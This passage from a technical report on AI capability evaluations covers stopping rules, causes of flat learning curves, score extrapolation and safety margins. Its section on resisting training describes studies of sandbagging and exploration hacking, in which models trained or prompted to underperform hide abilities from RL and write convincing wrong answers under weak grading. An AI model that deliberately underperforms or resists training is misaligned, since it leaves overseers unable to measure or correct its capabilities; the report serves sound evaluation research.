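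METR does not seem to have published a successor. In November 2025, its collection of evaluation resources was still labeled v0.1. Its 2026 recommendations, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, instead cover whether a developer's training may hide evidence of misalignment, whether the developer's internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up AI development. METR still tests new models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, so it may have better stopping rules that it hasn't written up.

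### optstop: when to stop repeating a test

UK AISI has published a much more precise rule, but it only covers how many times to repeat a test on a model that isn't changing. UK AISI's free tool, optstop, applies the rule, and *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the method. Evaluators often run every task the same number of times, even when some results are already clear. The tool stops testing the clear cases early, which frees the budget for the uncertain ones.

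As results come in, the tool calculates a credible interval, the range that probably contains the model's true score given the data and some starting assumptions. If the interval runs from θ_L to θ_U, its width is W = θ_U − θ_L. Testing ends on precision when:

W < δ

The main experiments used a δ of 5 percentage points and 97% intervals. The tool applies the rule both to repeated attempts at one task and to a group of tasks as a whole.

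Some intervals narrow too slowly to reach δ within a realistic budget. For these cases, optstop has a second rule, stabilisation, which fits a straight line to the most recent interval widths. If the slope is close to zero and isn't getting steeper, the tool stops because more testing would add little. If neither rule applies, the test runs to its planned length.

Stopping early is riskiest when a model rarely succeeds, because one success may be the most important result of the evaluation. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with δ, so the interval has to narrow to 1 percentage point instead of 5. It also makes the stabilisation rule five times as strict.

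Pilditch tested this safeguard on simulated data in which the model succeeded about 0.65% of the time. Without it, testing ended after 120 attempts with an estimate of 2.7%. With it, testing continued to 910 attempts and the estimate was 0.8%. The experiment applied the safeguard to any estimate below 10%, but the tool's default threshold is 1%, so an evaluator using the default settings might still have stopped early at 2.7%. Raising the threshold would be safer for dangerous capabilities with rare successes.

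The main validation of optstop covered nine combinations of score type and performance level, mostly with 200 tasks and ten attempts at each. Pilditch ran every test to the end and then checked where optstop would have stopped it. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs and changed the scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. The savings were 59% to 84% on pass-or-fail tests, which are common in cybersecurity, and at least 93% on tests with continuous scores. They would be smaller for an evaluator who had planned only two or three attempts per task.

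A narrow interval can still miss the true score. In one set of simulations, intervals that should have contained the true score 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Pilditch describes δ as a precision target that does not guarantee accuracy. An evaluator whose result is close to a capability threshold should therefore not rely on the interval alone.

UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. Money saved by repeating tasks fewer times could pay for longer attempts or more fine-tuning, but the optstop tool cannot determine whether the model needs either. If a model scores 40% and fine-tuning would raise it to 55%, optstop will still produce a precise estimate of 40%.

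### What it would take to apply this to training

optstop assumes that the order of the results doesn't matter. Pilditch warns that a model changing during the evaluation may make the stopping decisions invalid, and fine-tuning changes the model on purpose. If an evaluator fed in scores from successive versions as though they came from one model, the tool could report a narrow interval around an average that describes none of them.

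The evaluator can still use optstop unmodified within each check by freezing the saved version of the model and letting optstop choose how many attempts to make. The default 5-point interval is too wide to detect a 2-point gain. Narrowing it to 2 points takes about six times as many attempts, because the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of attempts.

To decide when to end training, a tool would have to estimate the gain per doubling of the budget, with an interval, and stop once the upper end of that interval fell below g. This is much stricter than stopping when the evaluator sees no gain. Suppose the evaluator checks the model at five budgets, each double the last, and it scores about 50% each time. With 100 attempts per check, a straight-line fit rules out only average gains above about 3 points per doubling, while with 1,600 it rules out gains above about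 0.8. Both curves look flat, but the first is consistent with a model that could gain another 10 points in four doublings.

The interval would also have to allow for repeated checks of the results and for differences between training runs, which testing a single run cannot reveal. Evaluators would also need to check the rule against real learning curves. They could do this as Pilditch did, by fine-tuning older models long after the rule would have ended training and measuring how many points it would have missed. No developer or government institute seems to have published such a comparison for a dangerous capability.

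## Why a flat learning curve may not be a ceiling

A stopping rule can end training when a model's score stops rising, whether training has brought out everything the model can do or has itself stopped working. Evaluators can't tell which has happened from the test score alone, so they also need to check for the faults that commonly flatten a learning curve.

### RL without successes

RL has nothing to reinforce when a model never succeeds. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is:

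(1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and the model makes 64 attempts at each task. Since 0.999⁶⁴ ≈ 0.94, every attempt fails on about 94% of the tasks, and those tasks contribute nothing to a training step. Four common RL algorithms share this weakness, according to *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The model would need about 3,000 attempts at a task for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

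A learning curve may also level off simply because the training tasks have become too easy and the evaluator has no harder ones. A task is wasted when the model's attempts at it all succeed or all fail. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) gives the chance of this as pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the model's success rate on the task and k is the number of attempts. At a 95% success rate, 16 attempts all succeed 44% of the time.

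In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model attempt each problem in a large mathematics training set 32 times. It failed every attempt on more than half of the problems. If the training system discards these unsolved problems, as Xiaomi's does, the average training score can look good while the model learns nothing from the hardest tasks. Evaluators can check for this by recording the share of tasks at each training step that had both successes and failures. If that share is close to zero, a plateau is very weak evidence of a ceiling.

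The curve can also stay flat for a long time and then jump. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a family of programming puzzles that a 4-billion-parameter model could not solve in 128 attempts. RL with pass-or-fail scoring produced no improvement. They then gave partial credit for the share of test cases a program passed, but this run levelled off after about 100 steps with almost no complete solutions. When they switched back to pass-or-fail scoring from that point, the model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Almost any patience rule would have ended the run before the jump.

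*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for such jumps. It also suggests that pass-or-fail scoring works best on tasks near the limit of the model's current ability.

### Getting the first success

Easier tasks can provide the first successes. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a small model a map of a star-shaped network and asked it for the path from the centre to a named tip. The model never succeeded on networks with ten branches of ten nodes each, and neither ordinary RL nor three methods meant to help when successes are rare raised its score above zero. The researchers then repeated ordinary RL with one change, adding an equal number of networks with five branches of five nodes each. The resulting model scored about 85% on the original task.

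Adding other easy tasks did not help. When the mixture included two-branch networks, the model learnt to explore only two branches before answering, which rarely works when there are ten. The training score levelled off at about 50% because the model solved the easy half of the mixture and almost none of the hard half. Evaluators should therefore plot scores on easy and hard tasks separately.

Qu and colleagues found that adding easier mathematics problems to training sped up early progress on the hard problems, but the model then levelled off below the score it reached by training on the hard problems alone. The model did better when the researchers gave it the opening of a human-written solution and let it work out the rest. The skill carried over to the same problems without the hint, and pass@8 ended about 13% higher than with mixtures of easy and hard problems.

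Hints may be the most practical of these remedies for an evaluator, because a specialist may be able to supply the first stages of a long task much faster than a full demonstration. Partial credit suits hacking exercises with several stages that a program can check. If the evaluator already has a few full demonstrations, a short period of SFT before RL can serve the same purpose, as it did for the password-locked models.

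### Settings that end learning early

The learning rate controls the size of each change to the weights. Many training programs lower it to zero on a fixed schedule, for example in a straight line:

rate at step t = starting rate × (1 − t/T)

If the learning rate decays linearly to zero over the planned number of steps, the last 10% of steps account for only 1% of the sum of all step sizes, so the curve will flatten near the end even if the model still has plenty to learn. Lowering the rate also often raises the score slightly as the weights settle, which makes the plateau look even more like a natural end point.

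One check is to repeat the run with the schedule length T doubled. If the plateau moves to the new end of the schedule, the schedule probably caused it. Another check, which takes less compute, is to resume from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate had fallen far and continue at a constant rate.

Other hyperparameters can also limit a model's scores. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose scores had levelled off after 3,000 steps of RL, using either the original 16 attempts per task or 512. With 16 attempts, the mathematics score rose from 61.7 to 62.1 and was 62.0 after 535 extra steps. With 512 attempts, the mathematics score reached 63.0 after 191 extra steps, and the coding score rose from 52.0 to 54.2. Using more attempts also raised the share of useful samples from 41% to 62%.

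So the first plateau was not a ceiling, but Liu and colleagues could raise the score only one or two points above it. That gain took 174 hours on 64 GPUs, or about 11,000 GPU-hours. The researchers also raised the learning rate to suit the larger batches, so the extra attempts may not explain the whole gain. An evaluator whose model is close to a capability threshold could start several short runs from the plateau, each with different settings, before concluding that the model has stopped improving.

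### Too little data or a faulty test

When a model memorises a small training set, its score on the training tasks keeps rising while its score on the held-out set levels off or falls, and more training steps won't help. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) describes training a small model on different numbers of attempts saved from the last step of an RL run. On one mathematics benchmark, training on 16 attempts left the model 3.3 points below the score it reached with all 4,096. The gap was still 0.7 points with 1,024 attempts and closed only with 2,048. Training for longer on the smaller sets did not close the gap, and some scores got worse. On a second benchmark, 64 attempts were enough to close it.

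The evaluator can test whether the curve flattened for lack of data by also training on half of the data and comparing the two plateaus. If the plateau is clearly higher with the full set, more data would probably raise it further.

Errors in the benchmark can cap the score however well training goes. Suppose 8 of 100 tasks have wrong answer keys or are impossible to complete. A perfect model would score 92%, and one that solves 90% of the sound tasks would score about 83%. If the capability threshold is 85%, the errors alone keep that second model below it. This matters less if the threshold is based on experts' scores on the same test, because the errors would have lowered their scores too.

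Finding these errors requires no further model training. Specialists can examine the tasks that every strong model fails, remove the faulty ones, and rescore the saved answers.

### Answers cut short

A limit on answer length can distort a model's score before fine-tuning, after it, or both. In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on twelve short-answer tasks, such as text classification and multiple choice, and then tested the models on school mathematics with two token limits.

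| Model | Token limit | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 192 | 19.5% | 19.5% | None |
| 4 billion parameters | 768 | 78.0% | 19.5% | −58.5 points |
| 9 billion parameters | 192 | 1.0% | 14.0% | +13.0 points |
| 9 billion parameters | 768 | 24.0% | 14.5% | −9.5 points |

Fine-tuning seemed to help the larger model and make no difference to the smaller one under the lower token limit, but it clearly harmed both under the higher limit. Before fine-tuning, the models reasoned at length and often ran out of tokens before answering. Between 66% and 85% of these responses contained no number. After fine-tuning, the models replied in about 20 characters, so the limit hardly affected them.

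Fine-tuning on short answers had apparently taught the models to skip their reasoning. An evaluator who fine-tuned a model this way could see its learning curve level off far below what the original model could do. Gan and colleagues recommend a token limit high enough for both the original and fine-tuned models to finish their answers without being cut off. The larger model's 24% is so far below the smaller one's 78% that even 768 tokens may have been too few for the larger model. The evaluator can count how many answers reach the limit, raise it until almost none do, and report the original model's score if it is higher than the fine-tuned model's.

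The same problem can occur during RL, because an unfinished attempt usually counts as a failure. Qu and colleagues warn that a low token limit can make easy problems look hard, and they allowed up to 32,000 tokens when deciding which problems their model couldn't solve.

The answer format can also hide what a model has learnt. In one of Gan and colleagues' experiments, training on a language task raised accuracy by 41 to 46 points when the test used the same format, but by almost nothing in three other formats. A held-out test should therefore include the format used in training, even if the evaluator also wants to test others.

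### When a model resists training

In exploration hacking, a model deliberately avoids the behaviour that RL would reinforce, so its learning curve stays flat even though it has the ability. Braun, Jang and colleagues studied this in a 2025 workshop paper, using models they had trained to resist RL on biology tasks. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to programming and to biology questions with a search tool.

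Researchers fine-tuned a model with 14 billion parameters to underperform on certain tasks, then used RL to try to restore its ability. On one programming benchmark, the original model passed about 65% of test cases. The altered model passed about 20% when the prompt contained a sign of a safety evaluation, and its score stayed flat during RL. In a biology experiment, RL improved the original model. It also improved the altered model, except in the situations where that model had learnt to underperform, where it got worse.

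RL mostly worked on Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models, which imitated a weaker model, whereas Jang and colleagues' models reasoned about how to underperform. How well RL works therefore depends on how a model hides its ability, and success with a simple lock doesn't guarantee success with a more deliberate strategy.

SFT worked where RL had failed because it supplies good answers, whereas RL relies on the model to produce them. On the biology questions, ten steps of SFT raised accuracy from 80% to 98%. On the programming benchmark, about 100 steps restored the altered model's performance, even though the examples came from a smaller model. Jang and colleagues had good examples in both cases, but an evaluator testing an unknown ability may not.

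A similar experiment used gpt-oss-120b, the model that OpenAI had fine-tuned before release. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* reports that Ryd and colleagues trained it to give wrong answers up to 90% of the time. RL alone almost always failed to restore its performance. When a weaker model graded the answers, it learnt to write convincing wrong answers, so the training score rose while accuracy did not. When RL used only ten verified examples, the model never tried the right answers. SFT on those ten examples recovered 83% to 99% of its performance, and SFT on a weaker model's answers followed by RL recovered 88% to 99%.

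These recoveries depended on the model being unable to tell training from deployment. When it could tell the difference and a very weak model supervised it, the share recovered fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science.

Both teams trained their models to underperform, so neither experiment shows that a model would resist training of its own accord. Jang and colleagues also tested frontier models by describing a training run to them, without training them. When the prompt included a reason to underperform and a strategy for doing so, accuracy fell by up to 58 points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Exploration hacking was rare when the prompt included little more than the fact that the model was in training.

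In another version, twelve frontier models had to find the information in files. An AI judge classified 17.9% of the attempts as exploration hacking even when the files contained the least information. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models can reason about resisting training but rarely act on that reasoning consistently enough to defeat the training. Their training experiments used only one family of models and one RL method, so another method might have recovered more.

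### Positive controls

An evaluator can check for many of these faults with a positive control, which means running the same training on a model known to have the ability. Password-locked models are useful here because the evaluator can measure the full score by entering the password. Suppose the control scores 20% when locked and 65% with the password. If fine-tuning raises the locked score from 20% to 61%, the procedure has recovered 91% of the missing performance. If the control levels off at 30%, the procedure has recovered only 22%, and a plateau in the model under test is weak evidence of a ceiling.

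Taylor and colleagues' auditing game shows why evaluators need models known to be hiding an ability as a control. Training against refusals cut refusal rates almost to zero, so it appeared to work, but it did not restore the two sandbagging models' scores. An evaluator who did not know these models were sandbagging could have concluded that there was nothing left to find.

The control also has to be difficult enough. In Jang and colleagues' programming experiment, RL restored much of the ability of a model trained only a little to underperform, but failed on one trained more. An evaluator who used only the easier model as a control would have trusted the procedure too much.

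A locked model may still be a poor guide to ordinary under-elicitation. To test for that, the evaluator could take an older model whose score rose long after its release, after somebody found a better way to elicit its abilities. They would run the procedure using only the methods available at release and see whether the model reached the later score.

Positive controls cannot reveal errors in the benchmark, because those errors also lower the control's full score. They also provide limited statistical assurance. If a procedure recovers the ability in all five controls, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level, even if the controls closely resemble the model under test.

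## Estimating the score a longer run would reach

A score that is still rising when the budget runs out is only a lower bound on what an attacker with a larger budget could reach. Evaluators usually estimate that higher score by fitting a curve to the scores so far and extending it.

### Three kinds of curve

Researchers often describe fine-tuning with a power law that has a floor:

L(D) = E + K / Dᵝ

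L is the loss on held-out examples after training on D examples (D can also stand for steps or compute). E is the floor, the loss that would remain however much the training data grew. K sets how far above the floor the curve starts, and β sets how quickly it falls. Each doubling of D multiplies the loss above the floor by 2⁻ᵝ. If β is 0.15, a doubling reduces that excess loss by about 10%, and halving it takes about 100 times as much data.

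A score rises instead of falling, so the same law has a ceiling, A:

R(C) = A − K / Cᵝ

Here R is the score after spending compute C. An alternative is an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cₘ / C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the starting score and A is again the ceiling. Cₘ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. When plotted against the logarithm of compute, the score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

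The simplest option is a straight line in log compute:

R(C) = R₁ + m × log₂(C / C₁)

R₁ is the score at a reference amount of compute C₁, and m is the gain per doubling of compute. The line has no ceiling but scores cannot exceed 100%, so its predictions must eventually be wrong.

The three curves can be almost impossible to tell apart over a short range. The S-shaped curve is nearly straight around its midpoint, and far beyond Cₘ it is nearly the same as the power law with a ceiling.

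Training loss and test scores follow different curves because small improvements in the model lower the loss but usually don't raise the score. The loss falls whenever the model assigns a slightly higher probability to the right tokens, while a long task may count as solved only if every stage is right. Suppose a task has ten stages and the model's success at each is independent of the others. At 60% per stage, the model completes the whole task less than 1% of the time. At 80% it completes 11%, at 90% it completes 35%, and at 95% it completes 60%. The score can therefore stay near zero for a long time, climb quickly and then flatten while the loss falls steadily. The loss is usually easier to predict, but capability thresholds are about what the model can do, so the evaluator has to extrapolate the score.

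### One learning curve, four forecasts

Suppose a model scores 40, 46, 51 and 55 after 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 steps, and the capability threshold is 65. The gains per doubling are 6, 5 and 4 points. The table shows four ways the curve could continue.

| Assumption | 4,000 steps | 8,000 steps | 16,000 steps | 32,000 steps | Passes 65? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-shaped curve, starting score of 30 | 57.5 | 58.8 | 59.4 | 59.7 | Never (ceiling of 60) |
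| Each gain is one point smaller than the last | 58 | 60 | 61 | 61 | Never (tops out at 61) |
| Each gain is 0.82 of the last | 58.3 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 65.0 | Just after 32,000 steps (approaches 73) |
| Every gain is 4 points | 59 | 63 | 67 | 71 | Near 11,000 steps |

The third row is the power law with a ceiling, where β is about 0.29. The S-shaped curve in the first row reproduces all four scores to within half a point. Its ceiling depends on the starting score, which the four measurements don't include. If the model had scored 0 before training, perhaps because it refused every task, an S-shaped curve would fit even better and level off at about 65, at the threshold.

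The evaluator can't tell from the data which row is right, so the conclusion depends on the functional form they assume. An evaluator who reports only the first row would clear the model, while one who reports only the last would conclude that an attacker needs less than six times the training to reach the threshold.

One-point errors in the scores are unavoidable with 100 tasks, and they make this worse. We can estimate the ratio in the third row from the first and last gains as √(4/6) ≈ 0.82, which gives a ceiling of 73. If the last score had been 54 instead of 55, the ratio would be √(3/6) ≈ 0.71 and the ceiling would be 61. If it had been 56, the ceiling would be 108, which is impossible.

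### Fitting early points and predicting later ones

An evaluator can test a formula by fitting it to the early part of a run and comparing its predictions with the rest. In the example, the first three scores give gains of 6 and 5. The fourth score should be 55 if gains shrink by a point each time, 55.2 if each gain is the same fraction of the one before, and 56 if the gain stays at 5. The actual score was 55, and all three predictions are within the margin of error, so all three formulas pass.

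This test provides little evidence because it covers a forecast only one doubling ahead, where the forms give similar results. In the third row of the table, the forecast passes the threshold four doublings ahead. To test a forecast that long on the same run, the evaluator would have to predict the score at 2,000 steps from scores at 125 steps or fewer, when the model may still be learning the answer format. Long runs on older models would be a better test, as they would for stopping rules.

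Doubling the training run once more, to 4,000 steps, wouldn't help much either, because the four forecasts are only 1.5 points apart there and measuring a score with a standard error of half a point takes about 10,000 attempts. At 8,000 steps, the forecasts are about 4 points apart. If the evaluator resumes training, they should first write down each formula's prediction.

### Forecasts for supervised fine-tuning

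Published tests of these formulas mostly extrapolate only a short distance. In *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models with 1 to 16 billion parameters on translation and summarisation. They fitted power laws with a floor, holding out the largest dataset in each series to test the predictions. In one series, they used runs with up to 4 million examples to predict the result for 4.5 million. In others, they extrapolated from 90,000 examples to 100,000, and from 20 million to 25 million.

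The average errors on held-out results, which also covered a larger model and different amounts of pre-training, were between 0.004 and 0.018. Some of the changes being predicted were about as small. According to the paper's fitted values for English–German translation, going from 4 to 4.5 million examples lowers the 1-billion-parameter model's loss by about 0.005, which is also about the average error for full fine-tuning on that task. Assuming that the extra examples would make no difference might have given about as accurate a forecast.

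Predictions for a larger model were sometimes much worse. When Zhang and colleagues extrapolated from models of up to 8 billion parameters to one with 16 billion, their predictions for English–Chinese translation were far off for two of the three training methods. They attribute the errors to the small number of model sizes and the largest model's unstable pre-training. This result is a reason to be wary of saving money by measuring a long learning curve on a small model and applying its shape to a frontier model.

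The training method also affects how fast the curve flattens. When the researchers used full fine-tuning, which updates all of the model's weights, each doubling of the data removed 6–10% of the loss above the floor. With LoRA, a cheaper method that trains only small additions to the weights, each doubling removed about 2–5%. LoRA often did better with a few thousand examples, and full fine-tuning often did better with a million or more. An evaluator who extends a LoRA curve may therefore underestimate what an attacker with enough data and compute could achieve through full fine-tuning.

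The predicted loss was usually a good guide to the quality of the model's translations or summaries. The correlation between quality and perplexity (a measure derived from the loss) was between −0.64 and −0.995 in 23 of 24 comparisons and −0.18 in the other, where −1 would be a perfect inverse correlation.

With small datasets, a plain power law can miss improvements that come later. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, fine-tuned 30 models on datasets of 200 to 1.6 million examples. The loss fell slowly at first, and only later settled into a power law. Their explanation is that pre-training has already taught the model as much as some number of examples would, so the first new ones add little. They changed the formula to:

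L(D) = E + K / (Dₗ + Dᵝ)

Dₗ, the "pre-learned data size", represents what the model already knew about the task. If Dₗ is 100 and β is 0.5, going from 200 to 400 examples cuts the loss above the floor by about 5%, while going from 51,200 to 102,400 cuts it by 22%. An evaluator with a few hundred expert demonstrations could see only the slow early improvement and wrongly conclude that thousands more would add little.

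The new formula had an average error of 0.007 on the data used to fit it, compared with 0.036 for an older formula with the same number of adjustable parameters. For forecasting, Lin and colleagues found it more reliable to extend a straight line on a logarithmic plot. Their procedure starts with the largest dataset the user can train on and repeatedly halves it, stopping when the results depart from the line. It selected a near-optimal model to fine-tune with hundreds of times fewer resources than training every candidate. But checking a model against a capability threshold requires an accurate score, not just the roughly correct ranking that is enough to choose the best of several models.

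### Forecasts for reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran the longest test of score prediction for RL in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 100,000 GPU-hours, fitted an S-shaped curve to the first 50,000, and used it to predict the rest. The curve's ceiling was 64.5%, and the actual score levelled off near 65%. With a larger model, they fitted a curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted the score up to 45,000. They suggest an error margin of 2 points for the ceiling, because three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings that varied by at most 1.5 points either way.

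The power law with a ceiling did far worse on the same 100,000-hour run. Fitted to the data between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 100%. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours instead lowered the ceiling to 74%, and the estimate was accurate only when the researchers used data from late in the run. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5% with either starting point. So even with data from half of a very long run, choosing the wrong formula could put the ceiling 35 points too high.

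An evaluator would struggle to reproduce this accuracy. Khatri and colleagues tested the model every 100 steps on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each, so random variation between attempts contributes a standard error of at most 0.4 points. Most dangerous-capability tests have far fewer than 1,000 tasks.

The forecasts also began late in the learning curve. According to the fitted values, the 8-billion-parameter model had made about 93% of its total gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% after 100,000. The second half of the run therefore added no more than about 3 points. The larger model had made about 90% of its gain when the forecast began. A model that is still gaining 4 points per doubling may be at a much earlier stage, and this study is weaker evidence about forecasts that start there.

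A fitted ceiling also applies only to the training method that produced the curve. Calculating the model's final outputs with more numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Allowing longer answers raised it from 61% to 64.5%, but slowed early progress, so the shorter limit looked better at first. An attacker who starts with the same model but uses a better training method could exceed the ceiling, even if the evaluator measured it accurately.

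Some runs don't follow any smooth curve. The researchers' first method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and they found that instability often followed when the length limit cut off 10–15% of answers. An evaluator who fits a curve to the earlier scores will not predict this instability, but can track the share of answers being cut off.

Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to scores on problems from the same collection as the training problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, also tested forecasts on other subjects. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics and programming. They fitted an S-shaped curve and a straight line in log compute to each run, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute.

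Up to step 200, the two formulas were often nearly indistinguishable, and on average both explained more than 99% of the variation in scores. After that, the scores of the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The model trained on both subjects levelled off on several benchmarks, as the S-shaped curve predicted, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. The better formula differed between the two runs even though both started from the same model and used the same algorithm.

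Forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average of all benchmarks, but less so for programming and planning. A cyberattack with several stages has more in common with programming and planning than with a mathematics problem, so forecasts of cyberattack capability may also be less reliable. The result for averages suggests that evaluators with several tests of the same capability should forecast a combined score, as long as the capability threshold also applies to that score.

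Cheng and colleagues also show mathematically why a good fit proves so little. In a simplified model of RL, the S-shaped curve and the straight line both approximate the same learning process over a limited range. The error stays below 1% even when the model's chance of picking a workable strategy changes by up to 30 percentage points over the fitted range. Scores in the worked example rise by only 15 points.

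None of these RL forecasts extended more than about one and a half doublings ahead. They support estimating what an attacker could do with two or three times the evaluator's budget, if the evaluator has precise scores and a stable run. The third row of the table requires an estimate at 16 times the budget, for which they offer little support.

### Forecasts over attempts

OpenAI's forecast that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges is of a different kind. It extrapolates over the number of attempts by an unchanged model, not over training. Wallace and colleagues fitted this formula:

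pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(kᵅ))

Here k is the number of attempts, p is the chance of success on each, and α reflects how similar repeated attempts are. The attempts are independent if α is 1, but if it is lower, a model that has failed several times will probably fail again in the same way.

Wallace and colleagues call this a naive estimate, and small changes in α can change it greatly. If p is 20%, the model would reach 75% in 7 independent attempts, but it would need about 300 attempts with α at 0.32 and about 440 with α at 0.30. If the fit relied on the same 16 attempts per challenge as the main scores, the forecast extends 23 times beyond the data. The formula also assumes that the score will eventually reach 100%. If the model could never solve 30% of the challenges, no number of attempts would bring its score to 75%.

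Whether an attacker would make 367 attempts depends on the attack. Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced group could make that many when searching open-source code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system. Further fine-tuning might raise p or make some of the impossible challenges solvable, and the forecast would then no longer apply.

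### Reporting a lower bound

An evaluator can also decline to extrapolate and report that the score is a lower bound. In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues took roughly this approach to inference budgets. They measured whether each curve was still rising at the largest number of tokens they allowed, using:

g = (R(C) − R(C/2)) / log₁₀2

The quantity g is the gain from the last doubling of tokens, converted into points per tenfold increase. A curve was treated as having levelled off if g was below 1 point. On the 71 hacking exercises, g was still above 1 point for all ten models at 50 million tokens, so their scores understate what they could do with more tokens.

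The rule classifies a curve as unfinished on little evidence. Each model made 355 attempts in total, five at each exercise, and two successes in the second half of the token budget are enough to put g above 1. An evaluator could apply the same formula to fine-tuning steps but would need much more data, because the model changes between checks and its score can fall as well as rise by chance.

A fixed token budget lowers scores much more on some tests than on others. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although the study used only 12 of them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. On a software engineering test and a medical one, larger budgets added only 0.3 points. In mathematics, the two oldest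 models levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving. A budget based on an older model could therefore be too small for its successor.

### Safety margins

A safety margin is an amount the evaluator adds to a measured score to account for elicitation they did not do. METR's 2024 evaluation protocol recommends one because the developer may improve the model before the next evaluation, and outsiders may improve it if they steal the weights.

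To estimate roughly how large the margin should be, METR measured the effect of OpenAI's work on GPT-4 separately from the effect of its own, in a study published in March 2024. The study used 195 tasks, including programming, web research and a few cybersecurity exercises. The original pre-trained GPT-4 solved about 5% of them, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 solved about 30%, a gain of 26 percentage points before rounding. This gain was comparable to the difference between METR's best GPT-3.5 Turbo agent and its best GPT-4 agent.

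METR then tried to improve the released model with better prompts, more tools, and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose by another 8 points, to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. METR concluded that evaluators should fine-tune a model to follow instructions and act as a basic agent before testing it. It also saw tentative evidence that large further gains are hard to get after competent fine-tuning of this kind.

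The lack of a statistically significant gain is a poor reason to set the safety margin at zero. Each of the two scores had a 95% interval of about 6 points either way. If their errors are independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to about 16 points, and a cautious evaluator would want a margin near the upper end.

The study also provides little evidence of what further fine-tuning could have added. METR could train GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which offered SFT and probably changed only a small part of the model. Among the obvious techniques it left out, METR lists fine-tuning the model that proposed actions on human demonstrations. OpenAI may also have done less to optimise the model for dangerous tasks than for those in the study, leaving more room for improvement on the dangerous ones. However, METR spent only a day or two on prompting the original model, so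 part of the 26-point gain may reflect a poor starting score.

Evaluators can also express a margin as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to multiply training compute to get the same improvement. The five- to twentyfold figure that UK AISI cites for elicitation techniques is a compute-equivalent gain. If the score on a dangerous task rises by 3 points with each doubling of training compute, a technique equivalent to five times the compute adds about 7 points (3 × log₂5), and one equivalent to twenty times adds about 13.

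The conversion depends on how fast that score rises with compute, which an evaluator may not know. The effect of combining techniques is also unclear. Two techniques each worth five times the compute would together be worth 25 times if their effects multiplied fully, but much less if they fixed the same weakness. In work for the non-profit SaferAI, Eli and Joel tried to estimate how these gains grow over time. They call their estimates very rough and conclude that the data are insufficient for good forecasts. They recommend testing combinations of techniques, and testing dangerous capabilities directly instead of averaging over many tasks.

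Newer evidence also suggests that one margin won't suit every test. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared thousands of models that developers and users had fine-tuned in different ways. It estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each amount of pre-training compute. The original pre-trained models were already close to that score on a broad test of knowledge, but far below it in mathematics and in following instructions.

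They also checked whether levels estimated from earlier models held for later ones. On four of six tests, the share of newer models below the estimated level was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, newer models exceeded the level more often than intended because training methods kept improving. An evaluator could use such estimates as a cross-check. If a fine-tuned model scores far below what other models have achieved with similar pre-training compute, the evaluator has probably not elicited its full capability. However, these are general benchmarks, and nobody has thousands of models fine-tuned for a dangerous task.

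In the worked example, the four curves predict between 57.5 and 59 at 4,000 steps. If the evaluator thinks an attacker could afford that much training and adds METR's 8 points for better prompts and tools, every forecast exceeds the threshold of 65. The developer would then have reason to add stronger safeguards, even without knowing which curve is right.

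## When further training teaches instead of reveals

The forecasts in the previous section count all score gains the same way, whether training revealed an existing capability or taught a new one. Some evaluations need to distinguish the two, and for these a fine-tuning budget can be too large as well as too small.

### Two questions with different limits

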